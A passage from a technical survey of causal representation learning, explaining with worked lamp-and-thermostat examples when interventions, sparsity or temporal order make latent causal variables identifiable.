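An intervention on one latent variable changes one equation of the structural causal model and leaves the others unchanged. This is much more specific than the varied changes that the methods for labelled groups rely on, so fewer environments are needed. With perfect interventions on each of five latent variables in turn, six environments are enough when the mixing is linear, and 11 when it is any smooth invertible function. By comparison, Ng and colleagues need 26 for a chain of five variables.

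The learner compares whole datasets, such as a thousand photographs taken normally and a thousand taken while a thermostat controls the temperature, so it does not need the before-and-after pairs that Brehmer and colleagues required. This matters in biology, where measuring a cell's gene expression often destroys the cell.

### The trace in two variables

Squires, Seigal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Causal Disentanglement via Interventions*, showed how a single intervention leaves a detectable trace when both the causal model and the mixing are linear. Suppose that brightness is Z₁ = N₁ and temperature is Z₂ = Z₁ + N₂, where N₁ and N₂ are independent normal noise terms with variance 1. Apart from a constant, the log density of the two variables is

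−½ · [z₁² + (z₂ − z₁)²].

Each variable contributes one square. Multiplying out the squares and collecting the coefficients gives the *precision matrix*, which is the inverse of the covariance matrix:

Θ₀ = [[2, −1], [−1, 1]].

Now someone steadies the lamp, so that the variance of its brightness falls from 1 to 1/4. The first square becomes 4z₁² and the second stays the same. The precision matrix changes by

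Θ₁ − Θ₀ = [[3, 0], [0, 0]].

This matrix has rank one, meaning that all its rows are multiples of a single row. In another dataset, the lamp is back to normal and a thermostat gives the temperature random values with variance 1, whatever the lamp does. The second square becomes z₂², and the change is

Θ₂ − Θ₀ = [[−1, 1], [1, 0]].

This matrix has rank two. The ranks differ because the lamp has no causes in the model, so its old and new squares both contain only z₁. The old square for temperature contains both variables and the new one contains only z₂, so the change involves two directions.

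The learner sees only mixtures of these variables, but an invertible linear mixing preserves rank. If the observations are X₁ = Z₁ + Z₂ and X₂ = Z₂, the two changes become [[3, −3], [−3, 3]] and [[−1, 2], [2, −3]]. Neither matrix contains a zero now, but their ranks are still one and two, so the learner can tell which dataset comes from an intervention on a variable without causes. The rows of the rank-one matrix also show how to compute that variable, since they are multiples of (1, −1) and X₁ − X₂ = Z₁.

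The thermostat makes temperature independent of brightness, which the learner can use to find the temperature. Any candidate a·Z₁ + b·Z₂ is correlated with Z₁ in the thermostat dataset unless a is zero, so only multiples of Z₂ remain. With more variables, the algorithm removes the directions it has already found and looks for a dataset whose remaining change has rank one.

Squires and colleagues prove that a baseline dataset and one perfect intervention on each latent variable are enough to identify the graph, the intervention targets and the variables, up to order and scale. Their result holds even when the noise is normally distributed, a case where ICA fails.

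In the worst case, fewer interventions are not enough. Without the thermostat dataset, the learner has only the baseline and steadied-lamp datasets. The spurious ICA solution, which has brightness and N₂ as its latent variables and no arrow between them, fits both. The learner cannot rule it out until someone intervenes on the temperature.

### Polynomial mixing and variables held constant

If the mixing is nonlinear, the covariances of the observations no longer reveal these ranks. *Interventional Causal Representation Learning* (Ahuja, Mahajan and colleagues, 2022) allows the mixing function to be a polynomial and uses *do-interventions*, which hold the target variable at a constant value.

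The method first trains an encoder and a decoder to reconstruct the observations, and requires the decoder to be a polynomial of the same degree as the true mixing. This step alone recovers the latent variables up to an affine transformation. For example, with one latent variable z and mixing of degree two, the learned variable ẑ and its square ẑ² must both be polynomials in z of degree at most two to reproduce the observations. If ẑ were quadratic in z, its square would have degree four, so ẑ can only be a multiple of z plus a constant.

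The second step uses the interventions, such as holding the temperature at 20 degrees while the brightness still varies. The method searches for a combination of the learned coordinates that is constant in this dataset. Any combination that included brightness would vary, so the constant one must be the temperature, up to scale and shift. Each such dataset identifies one variable, whatever happens to the others.

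The theorem requires the latent variables to vary in every direction but assumes nothing else about their distribution or graph, which may contain cycles. It also doesn't require anyone to act on the system. Ahuja and colleagues note that it covers a subset of ordinary images selected because they share a background colour.

A more restrictive condition requires at least as many observed dimensions as terms in the polynomial. Ten latent variables with cubic mixing would need 286 observed dimensions. This condition is sufficient but may not be necessary, since a simulation of this case with only 200 still reached MCCs between 0.97 and 1.00.

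When the mixing is not polynomial, the guarantee becomes approximate and requires several do-interventions on each variable, each at a different value. Ahuja and colleagues tested this on drawn images of two balls whose positions were linearly related. The MCC was 0.43 with one intervention per coordinate, 0.74 with three and 0.84 with five, and further interventions hardly improved it.

### Any smooth mixing, but linear causes

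*Learning Linear Causal Representations from Interventions under General Nonlinear Mixing* (Buchholz, Rajendran and colleagues, 2023) keeps the latent model linear with normal noise but allows any smooth invertible mixing function. One perfect intervention per variable again identifies the latent model up to order and scale, even if the learner does not know which variable each intervention targets.

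The proof compares how likely the same photograph is in two datasets. As in the proof for the iVAE, the mixing function's contribution cancels in the ratio of the two densities. In the example above, the logarithm of the ratio between the steadied-lamp dataset and the baseline is

ln 2 − (3/2) · z₁²,

and for the thermostat dataset it is ½z₁² − z₁z₂. These are quadratic functions of the latent variables, however complicated the camera is. Their coefficients come from the same rank-one and rank-two matrices as before. Buchholz and colleagues use this structure to show that the mixing function is identifiable up to a linear map, and the argument of Squires and colleagues does the rest.

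This also suggests a way to train the encoder, because a classifier that learns to tell which of two datasets a photograph came from must learn this log ratio. Buchholz and colleagues therefore train such a classifier, using a neural network whose last layer can only produce quadratic functions of the right form. This is an example of *contrastive learning*, in which a network learns a representation by telling two kinds of data apart.

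With five latent variables and 100 observed dimensions, the method reached an MCC of 0.99, compared with 0.59 for an ordinary VAE. On drawn images of ten balls, which have 20 latent coordinates, its MCC was 0.89, and it made about 11 errors in graphs with about 37 arrows. These drawings almost exactly satisfy the assumption of linear causes with normal noise, but photographs of a real system may not.

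Training was less reliable when the interventions changed the variances but not the means. In a repeat of Squires and colleagues' linear-mixing simulation, the neural network's MCC was 0.05, while a version restricted to linear encoders reached 0.90 and Squires and colleagues' own algorithm reached 0.83. The theorem covers this case, so the data contained enough information. Buchholz and colleagues explain that, without mean shifts, the training objective has many poor local solutions and the network often ends up in one.

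### No restriction on either function

Von Kügelgen and colleagues assume no particular form for the causal equations or the mixing function. Their theorem for any number of variables requires two different perfect interventions on each variable. Suppose a thermostat keeps the temperature around 20 degrees in one dataset and around 25 in another, with the same spread. The joint density of the latent variables is a product with one factor per variable, and only the temperature factor differs between the two datasets. The ratio of the two densities therefore depends only on temperature, and the effect of the mixing function cancels as before.

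Any other model that fits the data must reproduce this ratio for every photograph, and in that model the ratio also depends on a single variable. If the ratio always rises or always falls with temperature, that variable must be a function of temperature alone. Applying this argument to each pair of datasets gives component-wise recovery. The graph can then be recovered if the latent model is *faithful*, meaning that causal influences along different paths never cancel exactly.

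The learner must know which two datasets share a target, though not what the target is. But Ng and colleagues prove that, for interventions on single variables, knowing which interventions share a target is equivalent to knowing all the targets, up to the arbitrary numbering of the variables.

Von Kügelgen and colleagues can prove recovery from one intervention per variable only when there are two variables. Comparing the thermostat dataset with the baseline gives a ratio that depends on brightness as well as temperature, and a false model with the two targets swapped could reproduce it. They rule this out with a *genericity* condition, which requires that the normal and changed mechanisms do not match each other in a finely tuned way. They conjecture that a similar result holds for more variables, but the number of ways to swap the targets grows quickly, reaching 119 with five variables.

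The two-variable result was tested on 50 simulated systems by fitting a separate model for each possible graph and assignment of intervention targets. The correct model usually had the highest likelihood on new data, and only the correct model recovered the variables with a mean correlation coefficient (MCC) near one. Searching over all graphs and targets becomes infeasible even for moderate numbers of variables.

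Varici, Acartürk and colleagues (2023), in *Score-based Causal Representation Learning with Interventions*, proposed a criterion that avoids this search, at first for linear mixing. The criterion uses the *score*, the gradient of the log density, which has one entry per variable. In the lamp example, the interventions change the score of the latent variables as follows.

- Steadying the lamp changes it by (−3z₁, 0).
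- Switching on the thermostat changes it by (z₁ − z₂, −z₁).
- Replacing a thermostat that allows a variance of 1 with one that allows 1/4 changes it by (0, −3z₂).

An intervention changes only the entries for its target and the target's direct causes. Between two perfect interventions on the same variable, only the target's entry changes. A wrong encoder mixes the variables and so generally spreads the changes over more entries. The method therefore picks the encoder with the fewest changed entries among those that allow perfect reconstruction.

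In *Score-based Causal Representation Learning* (2024), Varici, Acartürk and colleagues prove that, under linear mixing, one perfect intervention per variable is enough for identifiability with any latent causal model. General smooth mixing requires no more than a baseline and two different perfect interventions per variable. Unlike von Kügelgen and colleagues, they don't assume faithfulness or knowledge of which datasets form a pair. Their algorithm takes the scores of the observations as input, so in practice users must first estimate them from the data.

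### Why soft interventions recover less

The thermostat was useful because it made temperature independent of brightness, which a soft intervention does not do. Suppose a fan halves the lamp's warming effect, so that Z₂ = Z₁ + N₂ becomes Z₂ = 0.5·Z₁ + N₂. The false variable W = Z₂ − 0.5·Z₁ then equals 0.5·Z₁ + N₂ without the fan and N₂ with it. A model with brightness and W as its latent variables fits all the data, including the dataset with the steadied lamp. In this model the fan is a *perfect* intervention on W. A learner who wrongly assumed that the fan cuts temperature off from its cause would return W instead of temperature, and could not detect the mistake from the data.

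Soft interventions also leave the graph less certain. In a linear chain Z₁ → Z₂ → Z₃, the learner can replace Z₃ with the sum Z₁ + Z₃. This new variable depends directly on both Z₁ and Z₂, and the model with the extra arrow from Z₁ fits the data equally well. In the linear case, Squires and colleagues therefore recover only the ancestor relations, meaning which variables are upstream of which others. They show that no method could recover more of the graph from the same data.

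Some soft interventions provide even less information. If an intervention changes only the variance of the temperature's noise, to 1/4, the second square becomes 4(z₂ − z₁)² and the precision matrix changes by a matrix of rank one. Temperature therefore looks like a variable without causes. Buchholz and colleagues prove that if every intervention changes only a noise variance, every causal graph is compatible with the data.

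*Identifiability Guarantees for Causal Disentanglement from Soft Interventions* (Zhang, Squires and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which a model with the causal order reversed fits perfectly. One intervention raises mean brightness (Z₁) by 1, which also raises mean temperature (Z₂) by 1. The other raises mean temperature by 1 directly. The reversed model has Z₂ − Z₁ as the cause and Z₂ as the effect. In this model, the first intervention changes only the effect and the second changes both variables, so the first appears to target the effect and the second the cause.

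Zhang and colleagues exclude such cases with a condition called *linear interventional faithfulness*. Roughly, it requires that if an intervention on a cause changes the distribution of its effect, adding multiples of other variables to the effect cannot cancel the change. The condition generally holds if temperature depends on the square of brightness, but it fails if the dependence is linear, because subtracting the right multiple of brightness then always cancels the change. The theorem therefore needs effects to depend nonlinearly on their causes, whereas the theorem of Buchholz and colleagues needs the dependence to be linear.

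Zhang and colleagues recover the ancestor relations under this condition, with polynomial mixing and at least one soft intervention per variable. They recover the whole graph under a further condition. This further condition rules out, for example, a variable Z₃ that depends on Z₁ and Z₂ only through their sum, because a model that used the sum as a variable would need one fewer arrow. The variables remain mixed with their causes even when the graph is correct. Varici and colleagues reach a similar conclusion for linear mixing if the causal equations are sufficiently nonlinear.

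Ahuja and colleagues instead analyze soft interventions by looking at the range of values a variable can take. Suppose the position of one ball normally limits where a second ball can be. An intervention that only weakens this influence may still let the second ball appear anywhere in the picture. The second ball's range then no longer depends on where the first ball is, even if its likely positions still do. In general, this lets a method recover only blocks of variables, up to an affine map. It can recover a single variable if that variable's range is independent of the ranges of all the others.

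A model learned from soft interventions can still make some correct predictions. Zhang and colleagues prove that their model predicts the effect of combining several of the interventions, and they apply it to pairs of gene perturbations. However, such predictions do not require the latent variables. If one intervention changes the factor for brightness and another changes the factor for temperature, multiplying the densities of the two datasets and dividing by the baseline density gives the density under both interventions. The same formula holds for the photographs, because the effect of the mixing function again cancels. Varici and colleagues prove a result of this kind using only the scores of the observations. A correct prediction for a new combination is therefore weak evidence that a model has found the true variables.

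### Several targets at once

Real actions often affect more than one variable, and the rank argument then fails. If someone steadies the lamp and switches on the thermostat at the same time, the precision matrix changes by [[2, 1], [1, 0]], which has rank two, the same as for the thermostat alone. Changing two unconnected lamps also gives rank two, so the analyst can no longer tell from the rank whether the target has causes. A rank above two does still imply, if the model is linear, that the intervention had more than one target.

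Bing, Ninad and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Linearly-Mixed Causal Representations from Multi-Node Interventions*, show how to recover the latent variables from do-interventions when the mixing is linear, whatever the latent causal model. In their example with three variables, each of three datasets holds two variables constant. One true variable varies in each dataset, so the number of varying coordinates, summed across datasets, is three. If an encoder mixes all three variables into each of its three outputs, every output varies in every dataset, and the total is nine. They prove that an encoder whose total is no higher than that of the true variables must have recovered them up to order and scale.

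The proof requires that, for any two variables, the first is constant and the second varies in at least one dataset. Two genes that every treatment switches off together would violate this. If experimenters can choose the targets freely, intervening on several variables at once takes fewer datasets than intervening on one at a time. For example, 16 variables can each be assigned a different four-digit binary code. For each digit, one dataset holds constant all the variables whose digit is 1, and another holds constant those whose digit is 0. Any two codes differ in at least one digit, so these eight datasets meet the requirement, while single-variable interventions would need 16.

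Do-interventions are a strong requirement because the target must have zero variance, which even slight fluctuation violates. *Linear Causal Representation Learning from Unknown Multi-node Interventions* (Varici, Acartürk and colleagues, 2024) allows the targets to keep varying at random, again with linear mixing and any latent model. If the environments are diverse enough, perfect interventions give full recovery and soft ones give recovery up to ancestors. These guarantees match those for single-target interventions, and the learner does not need to know which variables each intervention affected.

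*Beyond identifiability* (Lee, Jin and Aragam, 2026) shows that for linear latent models, the number of environments need grow only with the logarithm of the number of variables, even if the intervention targets are unknown. When a dataset holds some variables constant, the observations vary only in the directions that belong to the others. Directions common to two datasets must therefore belong to variables that are held constant in neither. The method works out the targets by comparing many such overlaps. It needs a baseline, the same separation of targets that Bing and colleagues require, and two noise conditions between which the noise variance changes by a different ratio for each variable. An experimenter who cannot control the noise may find it easier to run more interventions than to meet this last requirement.

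The table lists what each result requires and what it leaves unknown. "Rescaling" means that each variable is known only up to an invertible function of itself.

| Result | Latent model | Mixing | Interventions needed | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squires and colleagues | linear | linear | one perfect per variable | order and scale |
| Ahuja and colleagues | any | polynomial | one do-intervention per variable | order, scale and shift |
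| Buchholz and colleagues | linear, normal noise | any smooth invertible | one perfect per variable, no do-interventions | order and scale |
| von Kügelgen and colleagues | any faithful, two variables | any smooth invertible | one perfect per variable, plus genericity | order and rescaling |
| von Kügelgen and colleagues | any faithful | any smooth invertible | two perfect per variable, in known pairs | order and rescaling |
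| Varici and colleagues | any | linear | one perfect per variable | order and scale |
| Varici and colleagues | any | any smooth invertible | two perfect per variable, pairs unknown | order and rescaling |
| Zhang and colleagues | nonlinear | polynomial | one soft per variable | mixing with causes; some arrows, unless a further condition holds |
| Bing and colleagues | any | linear | do-interventions on several variables at once | order and scale |
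| Varici and colleagues | any | linear | diverse perfect interventions on several variables at once | order and scale |
| Lee and colleagues | linear | linear | about log d do-interventions on several of d variables, plus two noise conditions | order and scale |

The rows do not form a ranking from weak to strong. For example, do-interventions make recovery easy under polynomial mixing, but Buchholz and colleagues prove that under general smooth mixing, one do-intervention per variable is not enough even for recovery up to a linear map. An analyst therefore has to know which kind of intervention a real action is before choosing a theorem.

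### Premises that most of these results share

Most of the theorems assume that the mixing adds no noise and that each observation determines the latent state. Buchholz and colleagues can allow independent measurement noise, because deconvolution removes its effect from the distribution of the observations. *Multi-Domain Empirical Bayes for Linearly-Mixed Causal Representations* (2026) estimates linearly mixed variables from a limited number of noisy observations, but takes the graph and the intervention targets as given. Neither approach helps if one object hides another.

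Papers often assume that the number of latent variables is known, but this assumption is easier to relax. In the linear setting of Squires and colleagues, the number equals the rank of the precision matrix of the observations. Zhang and colleagues find it under polynomial mixing by looking for the smallest number of variables that can reproduce the data. Von Kügelgen and colleagues assume the number is known in their general theorem, but suggest that it might instead be estimated with existing methods for finding the dimension of a dataset.

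Hidden confounding is harder to deal with. Suppose the mains voltage affects both the lamp and the thermometer. One could add voltage to the latent variables, but the photographs would then have to reveal it, and most of the theorems would require an intervention on it. Von Kügelgen and colleagues leave models with hidden common causes to future work. The do-intervention result of Ahuja and colleagues does allow hidden common causes, because it assumes nothing about why the latent variables depend on one another. An analyst could still use it to recover brightness and temperature, but if they then drew a graph from the correlation between the two, they could mistake the effect of the voltage for an effect of the lamp.

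Finally, nearly every result requires an intervention on every latent variable. Intervening on several variables at once reduces the number of datasets needed, but each variable must still be a target in at least one of them. Ahuja and colleagues again require less, because each do-intervention identifies its own target even if other variables have no interventions and remain in an affine mixture. This suits an experimenter who can control the lamp and the thermostat but not the weather, and needs only those two as separate variables.

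## When does sparsity reveal the true variables?

The last section's results for interventions on several latent variables at once all assume linear mixing. Sparsity offers another way to identify the true variables. If each true variable has only a few connections, a mixed version of the variables usually has more, so a learner can choose the model with the fewest connections among those that fit the data.

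Researchers have assumed sparsity in the effects of actions on latent variables, in the effects of latent variables on observed features, and in the changes between paired observations. In all three cases, the number of connections matters less than whether each variable has a different set of them.

### Actions that affect only a few variables

*Mechanism sparsity* is the assumption that each action, or each past variable, directly affects only a few latent variables. Lachapelle, Rodríguez López and colleagues (2021) proved in *Disentanglement via Mechanism Sparsity Regularization* that this assumption can be enough for component-wise recovery. Their example is a video of a tree, a robot and a ball, in which someone steers the robot by remote control. A command directly affects only the robot, which may then push the ball. The learner sees the video and the commands but not the objects'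 positions.

A smaller example shows why this helps. Suppose a dimmer sets the mean brightness of a lamp (Z₁) and a dial sets the mean speed of a fan (Z₂). Both variables fluctuate around their means with independent normal noise of equal variance. Turning up the dimmer raises Z₁ by 1, and turning up the dial raises Z₂ by 1. With one row per variable and one column per control, the effects are

[[1, 0], [0, 1]].

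For the rotated variables U₁ = (Z₁ + Z₂)/√2 and U₂ = (Z₂ − Z₁)/√2, they are

[[0.71, 0.71], [−0.71, 0.71]].

The true model and the rotated one both fit the data perfectly, and the iVAE could not distinguish them because only the means change. But the true model has two connections between controls and variables and the rotated one has four, so a learning method that penalizes connections selects the true model.

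This fails if a single master switch raises both variables by 1. The switch raises U₁ by 1.41 and leaves U₂ alone, so the rotated model has one connection where the true model has two, and the sparsest model is wrong. Lachapelle and colleagues exclude such cases by assuming a version of sufficient variability, which requires an action's effects to vary enough, for example with the previous state, that no fixed change of variables can cancel them. Under this assumption the rotated model also has two connections, so it only ties with the true model. Adding more switches does not break the tie if every switch affects both variables.

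*Nonparametric Partial Disentanglement via Mechanism Sparsity* (Lachapelle, Rodríguez López and colleagues, 2024) extended the theory to any pattern of connections and a much wider range of distributions. Under its assumptions, the coordinate learned for one variable is not mixed with a second variable if some action affects the first but not the second. Complete separation is guaranteed if such an action exists for every pair of variables, in both directions. This condition can hold even when most connections are present. For example, if three actions each affect a different pair of three variables, six of the nine possible connections exist and the condition is still met.

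The theory also guarantees complete separation without actions if every variable depends on its own past and no two variables influence each other in both directions, again provided that the effects vary enough. The video of the robot meets this condition as long as the robot pushes the ball and the ball doesn't influence the robot. If the robot is programmed to follow the ball, each influences the other, and the theory guarantees only that the two positions can be recovered as a block.

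Lachapelle and colleagues tested the method on simulated data with ten latent variables and ten actions. They chose the connections at random and gave the method the correct number of connections, which a user would not normally know.

| Chance that each connection exists | MCC without sparsity | MCC with sparsity |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.58 | 0.69 |
| 20% | 0.67 | 0.85 |
| 40% | 0.67 | 0.94 |
| 60% | 0.69 | 0.88 |
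| 90% | 0.63 | 0.60 |

The method worked best at an intermediate density. At 10% density, about a third of the variables are unaffected by any action, so nothing distinguishes them from one another. At 90%, most actions affect nearly every variable, and the sparsity constraint no longer helps. Sufficient variability also mattered. Sparsity brought no improvement in a simulation where the effects of the past did not vary enough, although it still raised the MCC from 0.62 to 0.86 where the effects of the actions did not vary enough.

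These theorems allow nonlinear mixing and actions with several unknown targets, but they require that latent variables not influence one another at the same instant. For example, a lamp may warm a thermometer by the next frame of a video, but not within the same frame. In data without a time order, the latent variables can therefore have no causal links to one another, which rules out most of the systems in the last section.

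### Features that depend on only a few variables

The mixing function can be sparse too, if each latent variable affects only some of the observed features. Zheng, Ng and Zhang (2022), in *On the Identifiability of Nonlinear ICA*, use this sparsity to recover independent latent variables from nonlinear mixtures without labels, actions or time order. Their condition, *structural sparsity*, requires each latent variable to be the only common cause of some set of features. Equivalently, for any two latent variables, each affects some feature that the other does not.

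The reason is easiest to see when the mixing is linear and the latent variables are normal with equal variance, because every rotation of the variables then fits the data equally well. Each latent variable has a column of coefficients, one per feature. Rotating two variables mixes their columns, so wherever only one column had a nonzero entry, both now do. A well-chosen angle can usually cancel one entry, but not more. If the original columns differ in which entries are nonzero for at least two features, the true model therefore has fewer nonzero entries than any rotated one. If they differ for only one feature, a rotated model can have equally few, and if they differ for none, a rotated model has fewer. *On the Identifiability of Sparse ICA without Assuming Non-Gaussianity* (2024) proves that, in this linear setting, sparsity identifies the mixing only if every pair of columns differs in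 this way for more than one feature.

FM stereo radio is an example of columns that do not differ. It transmits the sum and the difference of the left and right channels, so both transmitted signals depend on both channels. If the two channels were independent and normal with equal variance, a learner that received only these signals and looked for the sparsest model would conclude that the transmitted signals were the original channels, because that model has two connections and the true one has four.

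For nonlinear mixing, Zheng and colleagues also require the derivatives of the mixing function to vary enough between states. Their main theorem applies only when the number of features equals the number of latent variables. *Generalizing Nonlinear ICA Beyond Structural Sparsity* (2023) extends the result to data with more features than latent variables.

Images rarely satisfy the condition if each pixel counts as a feature, because a pixel depends on a variable if it responds to that variable in at least one state. If two balls can each appear anywhere in a picture, every pixel depends on the positions of both. Zheng and colleagues tested their method on drawings of triangles, and four learned coordinates visually matched the rotation, width, height and grey level. They took this as a sign that their conditions may hold in practice. However, the triangle sometimes covers any pixel that changes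 when it rotates, so every pixel that depends on rotation also depends on grey level, and the theorem does not cover this case.

Exams are a better fit because the examiner decides what each question tests. *Discrete Causal Representation Learning* (Zhang, Wang and Gu, 2026) studies binary latent variables, such as whether a student has mastered a skill. The skills may influence one another, and data from a single environment are enough. The theorem requires two separate sets of questions, each with one question for every skill, and further questions that together cover all the skills again. With K skills, this takes at least 2K + 1 questions. Any question may also test other skills, so the exam needs no anchor features. The theorem also assumes that students who have all the skills a question tests do better on it than those who lack some.

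The questions that test one skill must not include all the questions that test another. Suppose every question that tests carrying also tests addition. Swapping the labels "can carry" and "cannot carry" among students who cannot add would then give a model that fits just as well and has the same pattern of connections. If the exam meets all the conditions, the skills are identifiable up to their numbering, except for a negligible set of parameter values. The causal graph among them is identifiable up to the graphs that imply the same conditional independences.

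### Pairs in which only a few variables change

*Weakly Supervised Representation Learning with Sparse Perturbations* (2022) assumes that the two observations in a pair differ by a fixed shift of the latent variables. In the simplest case, there is one shift for each latent variable, and it changes only that variable. An encoder that mixed the variables would make some shifts change several learned coordinates, so an encoder for which each shift changes only one coordinate recovers the true variables. If each shift instead changes a separate block of variables, the variables inside a block stay mixed.

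A good fit on these shifts does not confirm the assumption. Suppose the shifts are really (1, 1) and (1, −1), so that each changes both the lamp's brightness and the fan's speed. The same shifts change the sum and difference of the two variables by (2, 0) and (0, 2). A learner designed so that each shift changes only one variable will return the sum and the difference, and will fit the data perfectly. A third shift of (1, 0) would expose the mistake, because it changes both learned coordinates. The paper describes a similar test, in which some shifts are held back during training and then used to count how many learned coordinates each one changes.

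The changes need not be fixed shifts. Lachapelle and colleagues compare their condition with one that Locatello and colleagues used in 2020 for pairs that share a random subset of their variables. The 2020 condition requires each variable to have some chance of being the only one unchanged in both of two random pairs. Two variables that always change together cannot meet this condition.

Sparsity can also help without pairs if some variables are absent from some observations. The light from two lamps adds up in a photograph, so the mixing is linear if the camera responds linearly. Suppose each lamp is on, independently and at varying brightness, in half of the photographs. On average, one of the two brightness values is nonzero. Rotated coordinates are both nonzero whenever at least one lamp is on, which happens in three quarters of the photographs, so on average 1.5 of them are nonzero.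 Counting nonzero values therefore favours the true variables. If one switch controls both lamps, the average is 1 for both the true and the rotated coordinates, so counting can't distinguish them.

### What a sparsity penalty does in training

The theorems describe a learner that finds all the models with a perfect fit and picks the sparsest. Neural networks learn by small adjustments, which can't be applied directly to a connection that is either present or absent. Lachapelle and colleagues therefore give each connection a learned probability and limit the expected number of connections. The limit starts high enough to allow every connection, then falls gradually over the first 150,000 of 300,000 training steps to give the rest of the model time to adjust.

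Zheng and colleagues instead penalise the sum of the absolute values of the derivatives, which pushes weak connections towards zero. Their theorem is about the number of connections in the mixing function, but in their experiments they apply the penalty to its inverse. The inverse of a sparse function can be dense, so the penalty does not always favour the model with the fewest connections in the mixing function.

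Either approach needs a setting for how strongly to favour sparsity. If the preference is too weak, the variables stay mixed, and if it is too strong, the model loses real connections and fits the data less well. Lachapelle and colleagues chose this setting with a criterion that does not use the true variables, testing it on four simulated datasets whose connections allowed complete separation. In three of the four, the criterion picked the setting that produced the graph with the fewest errors.

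No setting helps if the true system is dense and a false model is sparser. Lachapelle and colleagues give a general example with linear dynamics, which two neighbouring rooms can illustrate. Each hour, a room's temperature, measured relative to its long-run average, is 0.8 times its own previous value plus 0.1 times the other room's, plus independent normal noise of equal variance. This gives four connections from one hour to the next, including each room's effect on itself. The sum of the two temperatures is 0.9 times its previous value plus noise, and the difference is 0.7 times its previous value plus noise. A model that uses the sum and the difference therefore has only two connections, and it fits equally well. A method that favours sparse models would return the sum and the difference, which do not influence each other, instead of the two room temperatures. A heater in one room would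 then change both variables.

### Is nature sparse?

The main argument for expecting sparsity is that the world consists of separate mechanisms. Objects mostly affect each other when they touch, and a person's action usually moves only a few of them. Schölkopf and colleagues' sparse mechanism shift hypothesis is a similar claim about changes in distributions. If each action in Lachapelle and colleagues' theory stands for an intervention, mechanism sparsity is a precise version of that hypothesis. *Learning Causal Representations of Single Cells via Sparse Mechanism Shift Modeling* (Lopez, Tagasovska and colleagues, 2022) builds the same assumption into a model of gene perturbations. With 100 perturbations, the model's prior gives each one about a 1% chance of directly affecting any given latent variable.

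Measured systems provide some evidence of sparsity. Zheng and colleagues cite a 2017 study by Busiello and colleagues, which found that active interactions in living systems, including ecological, gene-regulatory and metabolic ones, are often sparse. But these networks link quantities that biologists have already defined, such as species or genes. Their sparsity does not establish that the latent variables behind a measurement have few connections, or that those connections differ enough to tell the variables apart.

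Zheng and colleagues also describe cases where sparsity fails. If several microphones stand close together in a safari park, each records almost every animal. Simple mechanisms do not guarantee sparsity either. All the sun's rays affect shadows in nearly the same way, so the mechanism is simple, but each shadow depends on a huge number of rays. Social systems are also densely connected, so a change in interest rates affects borrowing, house prices, exchange rates and employment.

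Whether a system is sparse also depends on how often one measures it. If Z₁ affects Z₂ within a second and Z₂ affects Z₃ a second later, a camera that takes a picture every second can record a sparse chain, but one that takes a picture every two seconds also records an effect of Z₁ on Z₃. Gene-perturbation experiments usually measure cells some time after the perturbation, when its effects may already have spread to many genes. Lopez and colleagues expect each perturbation to affect only a few biological processes, but each process involves many genes, so a dense response among the genes would not by itself refute their assumption.

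Sparsity also depends on the choice of variables. The two rooms' separate temperatures are densely connected, but the sum and difference of those temperatures are sparsely connected. A sparse model that fits the data is therefore weak evidence that the underlying system is sparse, because the learner could choose variables that make the model sparse.

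## How does order in time help, and does natural video behave as assumed?

Shuffling a video's frames preserves how common each state is but loses how one state leads to the next. Several methods use the information in the frames' order to reject rotated versions of the latent variables. They differ mainly in whether they let the variables influence one another, and allowing more influence makes rotated versions harder to reject.

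### Segments with changing variance

When data have no recorded labels, their position in time can serve as one. *Unsupervised Feature Extraction by Time-Contrastive Learning and Nonlinear ICA* (Hyvärinen and Morioka, 2016) describes *time-contrastive learning*, which cuts a recording into segments and trains a neural network to tell which segment each observation came from. The latent variables must be independent of one another, and their distributions must differ between segments, for example because their variances change.

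As in Buchholz and colleagues' method, the classifier must learn a log ratio of densities, and the mixing function cancels out of this ratio. If the variables are normal with mean zero and changing variances, the log ratio is a weighted sum of z₁², …, z_n² plus a constant. The network's last hidden layer must therefore contain these squares, possibly mixed linearly, and linear ICA can then separate them. As with the iVAE, the variances must change independently enough, so n variables need at least n + 1 segments.

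Hyvärinen and Morioka tried the method on magnetoencephalography recordings, which measured brain activity through 306 sensors around the head. They trained the network on recordings of nine volunteers at rest, divided into segments of 12.5 seconds. In separate sessions, its features predicted whether a volunteer was receiving sounds, images, touches or nothing more accurately than features from the other methods tested. Nobody knows the true sources in these recordings, so the result shows that the features are useful but doesn't show that they are the sources.

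In the same experiment, when one classifier had to tell apart the segments of all sessions, the network mainly learned artefacts that differed between sessions. The theorem allows the sources to change but not the measurement, whereas a classifier will use changes in either. Hyvärinen and Morioka therefore gave each session its own classifier on top of a shared network, so that the network only had to tell apart segments of the same session.

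### Dependence between neighbouring moments

Even if the variances never change, the dependence between one moment and the next can help. In *Nonlinear ICA of Temporally Dependent Stationary Sources*, Hyvarinen and Morioka (2017) train a network to distinguish real stretches of a recording from stretches whose time points have been shuffled, a method called *permutation-contrastive learning* (PCL). With pairs of frames, the network in effect learns how many times more likely two states are to occur as neighbours than as a random pair. If the latent variables are independent processes, the logarithm of this ratio is a sum with one term per variable.

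For example, suppose that a lamp's brightness (Z₁) keeps 90% of its deviation from the average from one frame to the next, while a fan's speed (Z₂) keeps 50%. Both also receive independent normal noise with variance 1. The rotated coordinates U₁ = (Z₁ + Z₂)/√2 and U₂ = (Z₂ − Z₁)/√2 then follow

U₁ = 0.7 · (previous U₁) − 0.2 · (previous U₂) + noise,

U₂ = −0.2 · (previous U₁) + 0.7 · (previous U₂) + noise.

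Each rotated coordinate depends on the other's past, so a learner that requires independent processes can reject them. If brightness and speed both kept 90%, this dependence would vanish and the rotated coordinates would fit.

PCL guarantees full recovery only if the dependence over time is strong enough and differs in form from that of a normal process. For normal processes like these two, PCL removes only the nonlinear part of the mixing. A linear step must then use the difference between 90% and 50% to separate the variables.

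### The past as the varying condition

If a lamp warms a thermometer, the two variables are not independent processes, which violates the assumptions of both of these methods. *Learning Temporally Causal Latent Processes from General Temporal Data* (Yao, Sun and colleagues, 2021) later introduced LEAP, and *Temporally Disentangled Representation Learning* (Yao, Chen and Zhang, 2022) introduced TDRL. Both methods allow one variable to influence another as long as the influence takes at least one time step. In both models, the present variables are independent given the past, so the past can serve the same purpose as the label in the iVAE.

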